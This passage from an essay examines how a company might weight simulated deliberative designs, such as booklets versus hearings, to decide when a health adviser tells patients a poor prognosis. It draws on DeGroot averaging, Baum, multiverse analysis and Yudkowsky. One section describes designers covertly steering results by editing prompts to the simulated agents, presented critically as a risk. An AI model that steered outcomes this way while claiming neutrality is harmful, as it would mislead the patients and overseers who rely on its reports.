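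They defend the standard on the grounds that the process is fair, and do not claim that earlier polls turned out to be right. Such a benchmark can show that a chatbot or simulation moves opinion much as a Stanford poll does. But using it assumes the Stanford poll's authority, so the results give no reason to weight that poll more heavily than a citizens' assembly.

### Learning and the quality of discussion

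The company might do better to look at what happens during a deliberation. A verdict seems to deserve more weight if participants learned a lot, gave reasons and listened to each other. Hewitt and co-authors cite evidence that deliberative polls produce measurable gains in knowledge, which organisers can test by giving participants the same quiz before and after. The company could also use the scores that political scientists give to transcripts. Weights based on such scores would at least reflect differences of degree between fair designs, which a list of minimum standards can't.

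Turning a score into a weight takes another decision. Suppose booklet designs score 2.4 out of 3 on average and hearings designs score 2.0. Weights in proportion to the scores give booklets 55% of the total, and combined support is 48.2%. But someone could argue that a design scoring below 1.7 is worthless, so only the points above 1.7 should count. Booklets then have 0.7 points and hearings have 0.3, which gives booklets 70% of the weight and puts combined support at 50.5%. Climate scientists have the same difficulty even with good data. Knutti and his co-authors write that nobody agrees on how to turn a model's fit with observations, such as rainfall, into a measure of its skill at projection and then into a weight.

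Quiz scores also depend on who writes the questions. Questions about survival rates favour people who have just read a booklet, while questions about what patients go through favour people who have just heard from some. Gains also depend on how much people knew at the start, so a panel of nurses would improve very little and still know more than anyone else. It is also unclear whether learning drives the verdict, since it did not satisfactorily explain the changes of opinion at Europolis.

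Transcript scores have a different weakness. They measure how people talk, so they can't show whether the booklet left out an important treatment, or whether a shy participant signed the joint statement to avoid a scene. A widow's account of her husband's last week might teach a group more than any argument and still get a low mark for justification. If the company took its scores from simulations, they would be even less useful, because the Korean team's agents scored at least as well when they heard only themselves.

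Participants' ratings of the event might not help much in setting the weights either. In the DeliberationBench experiment, people found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these measures. But the six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views.

Whether any of these scores should affect the weights depends on what the combined verdict represents. If the designs are imperfect measurements of a single judgment, quality matters only as a sign of accuracy. Publics that argue well may be right more often, but the company has no known right answers to check this against.

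If the procedure gives the verdict its authority, quality might matter directly, and the company would have to say which quality. Someone who thinks authority comes from being informed would use the quiz scores, while someone who thinks it comes from fairness might refuse to use any score. A jury's verdict is just as binding when the jurors argued badly, as long as they followed the rules, and every deliberation that meets the standards of fairness might likewise have an equal claim to authority. I find this objection to scoring fairly persuasive when differences in quality are small, but much weaker if half the participants in one design never opened the booklet.

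Evidence about quality is most useful when it leads people to agree on a ranking. Suppose critics on both sides came to accept that hearings prepare people at least as well as booklets do. Hearings should then have at least half the weight. (Strictly, if the critics thought hearings were better, the booklet designs would no longer be defensible, but the company might keep them at a lower weight if the difference was small.) If the company divides the weight equally within each group, combined support can't exceed 47.5%, so the adviser must speak up and nobody has to work out the exact ratio. If the critics agreed instead that booklets were at least as good, combined support could be anywhere from 47.5% to 55%, and the company would still need to know how much better booklets were.

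## Letting the public or the designs choose the weights

Every formula for the weights needs an input that somebody has to choose, so the company might do better to consider who should choose the weights. It could ask the actual public or the simulated publics in its designs to choose them.

### Asking the actual public

Horne faces this choice for a single person with many ideal selves. He prefers his "trusteeship solution" to giving each ideal self a vote. The actual, imperfect person chooses one ideal self and should do what that self would want. The chosen self acts as a trustee, looking after the person's interests by its own judgment even when the person currently wants something else. Greenie, the environmentalist in his example, could choose her climate-scientist self or, if she found that life more thrilling, her eco-terrorist self.

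To apply this to the ensemble, the company would describe its designs to a sample of the public and ask them to vote on which to trust. Each design would get weight in proportion to its votes, because a public will rarely agree on one design the way Horne's person picks one self.

One objection is that people deliberate because their present judgment is poorly informed, and this method relies on that judgment again. Horne considers the same objection to his own solution. He replies that idealisation is meant to remove ignorance and bad reasoning, and every ideal self is already free of both. Whichever self the person picks, they won't drink petrol thinking it is gin. He therefore sees nothing wrong with letting the actual person make the remaining choice.

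This reply partly works for the company. Suppose people have seen the forecasts and vote tactically, so that everyone who favours waiting today votes for booklets and everyone else votes for hearings. The weight on booklets is then p, the share who favour waiting today. As p rises from 0% to 100%, combined support for waiting rises only from 40%, the average for the hearings designs, to 55%, the average for the booklet designs, so the designs limit the influence of uninformed opinion. But combined support still passes 50% when p is above two thirds, so the "considered" verdict on this question would match the result of an opinion poll with a two-thirds threshold.

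The company could hide the forecasts and ask only about the procedures. Most people would then have to judge designs they have never experienced, such as spending a day questioning a panel of experts. Horne avoids this difficulty because his choice is hypothetical, made by an imagined person who is aware of all their ideal selves. Real survey respondents have little reason to study the difference between a booklet and a hearing.

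Greenie also chooses only for herself. Horne says choosing gives Greenie ownership of her life, but a majority that votes for booklets chooses for the patients who voted for hearings as well. Even so, the vote would partly answer the complaint that no actual citizen has taken part in an ensemble of forecasts.

The company might try to respect the actual public without a survey by giving most weight to the designs whose verdicts are closest to current opinion. Horne rejects the equivalent rule for individuals. People idealise because their starting point is often mistaken, so closeness to it gives an ideal self no extra authority. For an ensemble, the rule would favour designs that change nobody's mind.

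### Who writes the question

Someone also has to write the survey about the weights. Suppose 72% of people choose booklets when asked which kind of deliberation they would rather attend, because a booklet takes less time, but only 45% do when asked which kind they would trust to make a rule that applies to them. Combined support is 50.8% using the first question and 46.75% using the second, so the wording decides whether the adviser may wait. The list of answers could also sway the public, as it could sway experts.

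The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups with opposing views find statements they can agree on, shows how much influence the author can have. According to Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation*, a language model generated the questions from a small set of examples, and the designers removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. Participants wrote opinions and ranked the machine's statements, but they had no say in the questions. Palomo Hernández objects that the AI system was setting the political agenda. He also argues that the design puts too much emphasis on agreement, and that the public should decide such matters democratically.

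But someone must first design the democratic process for choosing the design, and Seth Baum (2024) explains in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* why that first step can't be democratic. Anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must decide whose values count, how to find out what they are and how to combine them. Society's combined values can't settle these questions, because those values depend on the answers. The company would have to decide whether "the public" means all adults or only patients, and whether to use the mean or the median of their responses, before it could learn what weights the public wants.

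### Asking the simulated publics

The company could instead wait until the agents in each design have reached a verdict on the adviser, then prompt them to deliberate again, this time about how much each design should count.

Suppose the publics in the booklet designs give booklets 0.6 of the weight and hearings 0.4, while those in the hearings designs give booklets 0.1 and hearings 0.9. The company now has two proposed weightings and must decide how much each should count, which is the problem it started with. But it can use the publics' own answers again. It starts with any weighting, uses it to average the two proposals, and repeats the calculation with the result. If booklets have a weight of x in one round, then in the next round they have:

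new weight = 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x

The table shows the weight on booklets for three different starting points.

| Round | Start with booklets only | Start with equal weights | Start with hearings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.238 | 0.175 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each round halves the distance between the weight on booklets and 0.2. The weights settle at 0.2 for booklets and 0.8 for hearings, so combined support is 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 40 = 43%. This result is attractive because the company's arbitrary starting point doesn't affect it.

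The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the underlying model in 1974 to describe how people influence each other's opinions. In *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky 2022), each person i puts a fixed weight A_ij on the opinion of each person j, including themselves, and these weights add up to one. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions from the round before.

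If the two groups of publics averaged their verdicts in this way, support in the booklet designs would go from 55% to 49%, 46% and 44.5%. In the hearings designs it would go from 40% to 41.5%, 42.25% and 42.6%. Both approach 43%, the figure that the company got by averaging the weights. The final weights, s, satisfy:

s_j = Σ s_i × A_ij, summed over all i

A design therefore has a lot of influence if influential designs trust it.

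Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner turned this model into a theory of rational consensus. In their version, the weights express how much the members of a group respect each other's expertise. Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic, because it in effect gives everyone else a weight of zero. In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983), Lehrer and Wagner say that the final weights reflect the group's collective judgment of how well each member assesses the probabilities in question.

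Lehrer and Wagner also defend averaging with a theorem about combining probabilities for three or more mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. They require the group's probability for each possibility to depend only on the members' probabilities for that possibility, and to be zero if every member's is zero. Only a weighted mean, with the same weights for every possibility, meets both conditions. With only two possibilities, many other methods meet them too. The same mathematics would apply to shares of first choices for waiting, offering and telling, which also add up to a fixed total. But any set of weights meets the conditions, so the theorem doesn't help the company choose the weights.

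### When the weights settle

Wolitzky gives two conditions that together guarantee a single set of final weights, whatever the starting opinions. First, every member must trust every other, directly or through a chain. Second, the lengths of the loops of trust, meaning chains that lead back to the member they started from, must share no common factor greater than 1. Given the first condition, the second holds if at least one member puts some weight on their own opinion.

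The result can fail if either condition is not met. If the booklet and hearings publics each trusted only their own kind of design, their verdicts would stay at 55% and 40%, and the company's starting weights would decide the outcome. If each trusted only the other kind, they would swap verdicts every round and never settle. If the hearings publics trusted only hearings while the booklet publics still gave hearings a weight of 0.4, the weights would settle, but hearings would get all the weight.

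As the last case shows, this method gives more influence to whichever side gives away less weight. Let a be the weight that booklet publics give to hearings, and b the weight that hearings publics give to booklets. Booklets then get b/(a + b) of the total. Hearings get four times the weight of booklets in the example because the booklet publics give away four times as much as the hearings publics do. If a and b were swapped, booklets would have a weight of 0.8 and combined support would be 52%.

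The method's one advantage over equal weights is that listing near-duplicates need not change the result. Suppose the company lists three versions of each booklet design, and every public recognises them as near-duplicates and splits among them the points it would have given to one. Booklets still get a total weight of 0.2, and support stays at 43%. But if the publics spread their points evenly over all the listed designs, the duplicates again give booklets more weight.

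### Agreement without accuracy

A crowd that averages its opinions can arrive at the truth, but only under demanding conditions. According to Wolitzky, each starting opinion must be an independent and unbiased estimate of some fact, and every member's share of the final influence must shrink towards zero as the group grows. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks*, Golub and Jackson identify networks in which beliefs fail to reach the rational limit. One obstacle they discuss is "prominent families", small groups that keep a large influence however big the society gets.

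The company's ensemble has only eight members, four of which share 80% of the influence, and the members' errors are probably related. If considered judgment does not exist apart from the weights, the publics also have no fact to estimate.

It is also unclear why anyone should repeat the averaging. The first round already takes account of what each public thinks of the others. Later rounds add no information about booklets or hearings, and mainly increase the advantage of the publics that trust themselves most. Some philosophers who reject the model for factual disputes still find it promising for disputes about values, where reaching agreement out of mutual respect may be worthwhile in itself. But in a true consensus, the members adopt the result as their own view. A computer can multiply the booklet publics' weights until they match those of the hearings publics without any citizen adopting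 the result or coming to respect anyone else.

The weights also come from the same simulations as the verdicts. If the agents drift towards the model's existing biases, as they probably did in the Korean study, all eight publics may propose nearly the same weights, and the calculation will settle almost immediately. The company would then have measured the model's bias towards particular designs.

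### Why no procedure singles itself out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally against finding an authoritative way to idealise a person. He considers several ways to pick one, three of which resemble the company's options.

A person could use whatever method of reflection their actual attitudes currently favor. But people are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Telling them to use the method they endorse is then as unhelpful as telling a group divided over voting rules to choose one by the best voting rule. The approach also shields a person's current view of the method from criticism. Someone who learns that their preferred method would make them give up something they cherish may reasonably start to doubt the method. Similarly, a public that votes for booklets might change its mind on learning that the booklet leaves readers indifferent to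 dying patients.

**Idealised attitudes.** A person could use the method they would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, because someone has to decide which kind of reflection counts as ideal. Adding more checks doesn't remove the circularity. If each step needs approval from ten copies of the person thinking for a thousand years, it is hard to say why it shouldn't need a hundred copies, or a billion years. The company likewise can't use the deliberated views of its publics without first deciding how much each public counts. Repeating the calculation hides this decision, because it treats the weights each public gives the others as authoritative.

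**Self-endorsement.** A person could accept only methods whose results would lead them to choose the same method again. Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass. He imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists who are glad they read it, but brainwashed people might also be glad they were brainwashed. In the example, the booklet publics give most of the weight to booklets and the hearings publics give most to hearings, so both kinds of design pass.

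Carlsmith concedes that this doesn't mean anything goes. People who can't agree on a voting rule can still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses horribly. Similarly, hardly any of a person's plausible ideal selves would devote their life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if those selves agreed on little else.

This concession helps the company more than the repeated calculation does. The booklet publics' weighting gives 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 49%, and the hearings publics' gives 41.5%. Both are below half, and so is every average of the two. The publics disagree about the weights, but neither group proposes weights that would let the adviser wait, so the company doesn't need the 43% to rule out waiting.

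Where such agreement is missing, Carlsmith thinks people must choose which of their hypothetical selves to listen to, and that this choice partly creates their values instead of discovering them. His position is close to Horne's, but he is more willing to let the actual person reject every ideal self. This conclusion is uncomfortable for a company because a person who creates their own values answers mainly to themselves, while a company that chose the weights this way would be creating values for its patients.

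### Uncertainty about handling uncertainty

Moral philosophers face a similar regress. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true can adopt a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as following the most probable theory. But they may also be unsure which rule to adopt, and then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli responds that rationality is relative to a level of uncertainty. An action can be rational relative to a person's uncertainty about moral theories, whatever they would say about the levels above. For the company, this would justify a statement such as "given these weights, the answer is no", but it wouldn't help someone who disputes the weights.

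Other philosophers stop the regress by holding that at least one norm applies to people whether or not they believe in it. The company could treat equal weights as such a norm, but it would have to explain why this norm is exempt from doubt when the experts disagree about it.

Philip Trammell found conditions under which the regress does no harm. If it makes sense to say how much better one action is than another, and the rules at each level meet some fairly weak requirements, the values they assign to a given action converge on a single number at higher levels. This number is a fixed point, meaning that going up another level would leave it unchanged.

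As a simplified example, suppose the company can't decide whether to combine 55% and 40% with the ordinary mean or with the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The ordinary mean is 47.5% and the geometric mean is 46.9%. If the company applies both rules again to these two results, it gets about 47.2% from each. There is now almost no difference between the rules' results, so the company doesn't have to decide which rule is right.

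But the fixed point depends on which rules the company considers. Suppose it is undecided between the ordinary mean and a cautious rule that uses the lowest figure. The two rules give 47.5% and 40% at the first level, then 43.75% and 40% at the second, and the results approach 40%, which is a no. If the company replaces the cautious rule with one that uses the highest figure, the results approach 55%, which is a yes.

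Trammell's result answers the worry that a person could never finish deciding. The company's problem is that it can finish in many ways and has no agreed reason to prefer one. Shackel's regress, in which every average over weightings needs its own weights, might also end at a fixed point, but someone would still have chosen the rules that led there.

### How the builder can steer the result

So far the company has been trying in good faith to find fair weights. Baum asks what happens when the people who design such a system care about the outcome. He divides their decisions into three kinds: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Because each decision has several defensible answers, designers can, in his words, choose "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason", by working out which answer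 gives them the outcome they want and then defending it on principle.

In an ensemble, the designs take the place of the voters. When all eight designs are weighted equally and combined by taking the mean, combined support is 47.5% and the adviser must speak up. A company that wanted the opposite answer could get it by making any one of the changes in the table.

| Decision | Change | Reason it could give | Result |
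|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Admit only designs with mixed groups | People hear a wider range of arguments | 51.75% |
| Measurement | Set the weights by asking people which format they would rather attend | A deliberation should suit the public | 50.8% |
| Aggregation | Use the median | Extreme forecasts distort the mean | 51.5% |

Each of these reasons is respectable, and an honest company might make the same change. Baum compares such choices to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw districts to help their own side. He also notes that American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia match their electoral interests. He worries that a biased system could make a decision look legitimate, as sham elections do for authoritarian governments.

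The procedural methods make this kind of steering harder to see. If the company gives booklets twice the weight of hearings, critics can see the ratio and object to it. If the simulated publics set the weights, the company can get a similar ratio by editing the prompts. Suppose it tells the agents in the booklet designs that careful written information is hard to improve on, and tells those in the hearings designs to keep an open mind about other formats. The booklet publics now give hearings only 0.15, and the hearings publics give booklets 0.4. Booklets end up with 0.4/0.55, or about 73% of the weight, and combined support is 50.9%. The company could still truthfully say that it had let the publics decide. In the Korean study, adding one line to the prompt stopped GPT-6-sol's agents from changing sides.

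Outsiders can interfere too. Baum mentions hackers, people who trick or pressure the designers, and campaigns to change what the public values. He adds that if AI systems ever had standing, someone could dominate the result by copying software. Adding near-duplicate designs to an ensemble does something similar on a smaller scale and takes almost no effort.

Baum doesn't regard all such influence as bad, since education also changes what people value. A patients' group would improve the vote on the weights by explaining to voters what a hearing is like, but corrupt it by spreading false stories about booklets. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that this standard can't come from society's combined values, because it affects what those values turn out to be. Designers could take it from an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what people currently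 value, or let the public decide only within limits that such a theory sets. One limit might be that the health adviser must never stay silent if that would make a patient miss a treatment, whatever the ensemble's verdict.

If the company uses a survey or simulated publics to set the weights, it should also fix the wording of the questions and prompts before seeing any forecasts. An outside body could write them. Fixing the wording early protects against steering only to the extent that people can't guess the forecasts, and a company that has tried a few booklets on its own staff may already have a good idea of which way the booklets lean.

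## Using the ensemble without settling on one weighting

The company could leave the dispute about weights open and act only on robust verdicts, which stay the same under every weighting in a stated range. The question of whether the adviser may wait has no robust verdict, even if every design's weight must be between half and double its equal share, but a slightly different question does have one.

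### A third option

Suppose someone at the company proposes letting patients decide in advance. When patients sign up, before any test, the adviser would ask all of them whether they want to hear a poor prognosis at once or only if they ask. Because everyone gets the question, patients couldn't infer anything about their results from being asked.

The company forecasts how many participants would approve of each policy, and participants may approve of more than one. For simplicity, the share approving of waiting equals the share who said yes to the original question, and the share approving of telling unprompted equals the share who said no. The table orders the designs by the share approving of waiting.

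| Design | Wait (%) | Tell (%) | Decide in advance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings, like-minded groups, secret ballot | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Hearings, like-minded groups, joint statement | 35 | 65 | 62 |
| Hearings, mixed groups, secret ballot | 44 | 56 | 61 |
| Hearings, mixed groups, joint statement | 51 | 49 | 63 |
| Booklet, like-minded groups, secret ballot | 52 | 48 | 70 |
| Booklet, mixed groups, secret ballot | 54 | 46 | 66 |
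| Booklet, like-minded groups, joint statement | 56 | 44 | 68 |
| Booklet, mixed groups, joint statement | 58 | 42 | 64 |

The lowest share for deciding in advance is 60%, so its combined support is at least 60% whatever the weights. People who disagree about booklets and hearings can still agree that the public would accept this policy.

### What every design supports

Under unanimity, the company accepts a policy only if it has majority support in every design. Deciding in advance passes, but waiting and telling fail. This is the same as requiring a majority under every weighting, because one of those weightings puts all the weight on the least favourable design. Carlsmith relied on the same idea when he conceded that people who can't agree on a voting rule may still all reject a terrible outcome.

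Philosophers have a similar way of handling vague words. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. For example, the way people use "tall" is consistent with many different minimum heights. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, and *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) calls such a sentence "supertrue". "A man of two metres is tall" is supertrue. "A man of 1.78 metres is tall" is true under some cut-offs and false under others, so on the traditional view it is neither true nor false.

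By analogy, "what the public would conclude" is a vague expression, and each defensible design is one acceptable way of making it precise. It is then true that the public would accept deciding in advance, but neither true nor false that it would accept waiting. On this view, there are no correct weights for a company to find, just as there is no exact height at which men become tall.

Unanimity also avoids the discursive dilemma, in which a majority of designs accepts each of two premises but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, Varzi (2007) describes the more popular supervaluationist definition of validity, on which an argument is valid if its conclusion is true under every way of making the words precise whenever its premises are. Similarly, if each design's verdicts are complete and consistent, anything that follows from unanimous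 verdicts is also unanimous. But in the earlier example, the three designs did not all agree on either premise or on the conclusion, so unanimity would avoid the contradiction by accepting none of them.

Near-duplicates also no longer affect the verdict. If the company lists three versions of a booklet with the same forecast, the lowest forecast in the set stays the same.

But unanimity is more sensitive to forecasting errors than an average is. Suppose again that each forecast has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight real events would produce a majority for deciding in advance is only 48%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance rises to about 68%, because the forecasts then tend to be right or wrong together. With the same correlation, the true equally weighted average has about a 96% chance of being above 50%. The company can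 say that all eight forecasts agree, but it should be much less confident that all eight real events would produce a majority for deciding in advance.

### A range of weightings

The company can also use some of the weightings, rather than just one or all of them. The theory of imprecise probabilities represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports that some see this as a natural way around problems with precise probabilities. For example, a forecaster with little evidence might say that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60% without picking a single number. The company can likewise state which weightings it considers reasonable and accept whatever holds under all of them.

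If each design gets between half and double an equal share of the weight, combined support for deciding in advance lies between 62.6% and 66.3%. Support for waiting can still fall on either side of 50%, so the company gets no verdict on it.

A set of weightings can also be used to compare options. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines a rule called maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution in their set. They may choose any option unless they prefer another to it. If the company applies this rule to support and compares only waiting and telling, it may choose either.

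The company can rule out waiting, because deciding in advance has more support in all eight designs. Telling has more support than deciding in advance in two designs, by 10 points in one and 3 in the other, so it remains permissible if the company allows every weighting. Within the half-to-double limits, deciding in advance beats telling by at least 4.1 points and is the only permissible policy. A majority approves of deciding in advance under every weighting, but whether it is the most popular policy depends on the limits.

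The philosopher Adam Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities may make a series of choices that together leave them worse off. They may turn down a bet that wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, then turn down the reverse bet, although taking both would guarantee $5. Suppose adding a recorded message from a doctor to a policy raises its approval by 15 points in the booklet designs and lowers it by 10 in the hearings designs, while adding a printed summary lowers it by 10 in the booklet designs and raises it by 15 in the hearings designs. The company may similarly reject each change, although making both would raise approval by five points in every design if their effects add up. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not made his case against imprecise probabilities. Whoever is right, the company should forecast support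 for related changes together as well as separately.

### Choosing by the worst case

Unanimity and sets of weightings may leave the company without an answer, but worst-case rules always give one unless options tie. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest support across the designs is highest. An option's regret in a design is how far its support falls short of the most popular option's, and minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

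| Rule | Only waiting and telling | With deciding in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No verdict | Decide in advance |
| Weights from half to double the equal share | No verdict | Decide in advance |
| Maximin | Tell, with lowest support of 42% against 30% for waiting | Decide in advance, with lowest support of 60% |
| Minimax regret | Tell, with largest regret of 16 points against 40 for waiting | Decide in advance, with largest regret of 10 points |

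When the designs split between waiting and telling, both worst-case rules choose telling because of one design, the hearings with like-minded groups and a secret ballot. The five designs that favour waiting do not change this result because their majorities are small.

An option that loses can also change which option wins under minimax regret. Suppose the company replaces the option of deciding in advance with that of sending patients a sealed letter containing the prognosis. The letter has 90% approval in the booklet designs and 15% in the hearings designs. Its largest regret is 55 points, so it loses, but it raises the largest regret for telling to 48 points. Waiting still has a largest regret of 40 points, so waiting now wins. Maximin doesn't have this problem, since an option's lowest support stays the same when other options are added.

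Worst-case rules make most sense if one of the designs will actually be used. For example, if a regulator is going to hold a panel and the company doesn't know which design it will use, the company may want to avoid a policy that the panel would overwhelmingly reject. If all the designs are hypothetical, it is less clear why the choice of policy should depend on the least favourable one.

### How the list of options helps

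The company found a robust verdict without learning anything new about its designs, by adding an option that leaves the disputed choice to each patient. It could easily have missed that option. A company that wanted to keep its current policy could leave the option out and truthfully report that the ensemble supports no change.

Some options pass only because they are so vague. Perhaps 95% of participants in every design would agree that the adviser should treat patients with respect, but the adviser couldn't use that to decide when to speak. A company could also make a disputed policy robust by adding something popular. If offering free calls with a nurse raised approval of waiting by 25 points in every design, the package would have between 55% and 83% support. The robust verdict would apply to the whole package, which most people might approve of mainly because of the nurse calls.

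Deciding in advance is a more substantial policy than the first of these, but it also leaves some cases unsettled. If three in ten patients skip the question when they sign up, the adviser still needs a rule for whether to wait or tell them. The company could make the question compulsory, but some patients would click whichever answer came first, and the company chooses the order.

### How scientists display disagreement

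Scientists can often analyse the same data in several defensible ways. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed running all the reasonable analyses and showing every result, so that readers can see how fragile a finding is and which choices it depends on. They called this a multiverse analysis.

Steegen and her co-authors tested the idea on a published claim that women's religiosity changes with their fertility, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers surveyed 275 women in their first study and reported a statistically significant result (p = 0.012). They had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle to call fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, whom to exclude, and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" was single. Steegen and her co-authors took most of the alternative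 choices from the original researchers' earlier papers. Only seven of the 120 consistent combinations gave a significant result.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a related method in *Specification curve analysis* (2020). Researchers list the justified, non-redundant analyses, plot the results to show which decisions matter, and then test them jointly. When Simonsohn and colleagues checked three published findings about distinctively Black names and hurricane names, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

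Much like the plot, the table of eight designs shows a pattern that the average of 47.5% hides. All three designs with a majority against waiting use hearings, and all four booklet designs have a majority for waiting.

The joint test brings back weights, because its test statistics include two that count every analysis equally. According to HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, these are the median effect across all the analyses and the share with a significant effect in the predicted direction. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman pass on a warning about an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be correct. In the example, five of the eight designs favour waiting, but that doesn't mean there is a 62.5% chance that the public would. The alternative is to treat any result that appears even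 once as possible, which is close to the reasoning behind unanimity. Rohrer and her co-authors concede that people usually find this alternative unattractive.

A large set of analyses can also mislead if some are worse than others. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated data in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They generated 1,216 analyses by combining common choices without asking whether each was justified, and the median estimate was 0.01. About 99% of the analyses had flaws that researchers could have identified in advance, such as relying on a single poor measure of inflammation. Removing these left two sets of six analyses. They kept the sets apart because each assumed a different causal role for fatigue and, in their scenario, nobody knew which was right.

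Del Giudice and Gangestad say that only interchangeable alternatives belong in the same set. If one alternative is clearly better, researchers should use it, and if they can't tell, they should explore the alternatives separately. The company could analyse booklets and hearings separately if it suspected that one prepared people better but didn't know which. All four booklet designs favour waiting. Among the hearings designs, support for waiting never exceeds 44.6% if each design's weight stays between half and double its equal share. The company could then report that the answer depends on how people learn about the subject, rather than that the public has no view. It would still have to tell the adviser what to do, but it would know which disagreement to investigate.

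### Varying the simulation as well

The company also has many defensible ways to simulate each public. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices matter for "silicon samples", the simulated respondents that some social scientists use in place of people. He started with 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He then simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, and the personal details and number of questions in the prompt.

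The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 for real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. The closest simulation gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting one step changed the result to −0.18. The comparison is noisy because the sample is small, and correlations in two random halves of the human data typically differed by 0.24. This noise doesn't explain the spread among the simulations, which covered the same range even when Cummins set the randomness to zero.

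In a second test, he repeated part of an influential study of American voters in 66 ways. The pattern of associations in the original simulation had correlated with the pattern in the human data at 0.72. Among the 53 versions that produced usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The settings that did best here had done poorly on the two questionnaires, so a company can't rely on settings that worked elsewhere.

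Choosing settings on a small sample of real data is also risky. Cummins picked the simulation that best matched half of the 85 people. Its correlation differed from theirs by 0.003, but from the other half's by 0.381. In the voter study, which had 500 people, the chosen settings worked nearly as well on the second half. Cummins recommends that researchers list the plausible settings beforehand and show the results for all of them. He cautions that his findings concern simulated surveys and may not carry over to simulations of behaviour.

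If the company followed this advice with ten sets of settings, it would have 80 forecasts but still only eight designs. If a design's forecast changes with the settings, that reflects forecasting error, but the designs may really lead to different verdicts. The company should therefore check first whether each design's verdict stays the same when the settings change, and then whether the designs agree. Passing the first check is only weak evidence that a forecast is right, since all six models in the Korean reactor study agreed on the wrong answer after the debate.

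### When no verdict is robust

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considered what an AI should do when people's idealised wishes don't give a clear answer. The wishes may be unpredictable, which he called "spread", as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. They may also contradict each other, which he called "muddle", as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. If there is too much of either, his AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

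A split between designs resembles what Yudkowsky calls spread, but spread comes from chance, missing information or calculations that are too hard. The designs could disagree even if the company forecast each one's result perfectly.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before steering people towards a particular future than before preventing one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this may be a poor reason to encourage people to eat cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying all of it.

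This asymmetry is hard to apply to the health adviser, because staying silent is one of the disputed policies. The company could abstain by no longer using the adviser for tests that may reveal a poor prognosis and sending those patients to a doctor. That takes neither side, but patients who can't get an appointment may be worse off than under either policy. Keeping the current policy is easier and lets patients know what to expect, although the company may have adopted it for no good reason.

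The company could also hold real deliberations, but these would only correct its forecasts. Asking the patients is more promising where each can have a different answer, which is why deciding in advance works so well. Asking them wouldn't work for a rule that has to be the same for everyone, such as how much of its computing budget the company spends on checking diagnoses.

Finally, the company could choose the action that is easier to reverse. The adviser can't take the news back once it has shared it, so this rule favours waiting for a short, fixed period, unless a treatment has to start sooner. But waiting is only partly reversible, because a patient with two months to live can't get back a lost week. Maximin and minimax regret both favoured telling instead, so people who agree that no verdict is robust can still reasonably disagree about what to do.

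### Defaults, vetoes and the edge of the set

If the company changes its default policy only when every design supports the change, whoever set the default has most of the power. The three designs with majorities against waiting would not be enough to change a default of waiting, nor would the five with majorities for waiting be enough to change a default of telling. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about his own proposal. He feared that its rules would create too much inertia and might require "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could improve them. The company can reduce the advantage of whoever sets the default by choosing the default before it sees any forecasts, for a reason other than support, such as reversibility. It can also give the default an expiry date, so that someone has to defend it again.

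Requiring unanimity also lets a single design block a policy. If the company admits a ninth design with 10% approval for deciding in advance, that policy loses its unanimous support, however popular it is in the other eight. Allowing only a limited range of weights reduces this problem. If every design counts for between half and double its equal share, combined support for deciding in advance is still at least 50.9%.

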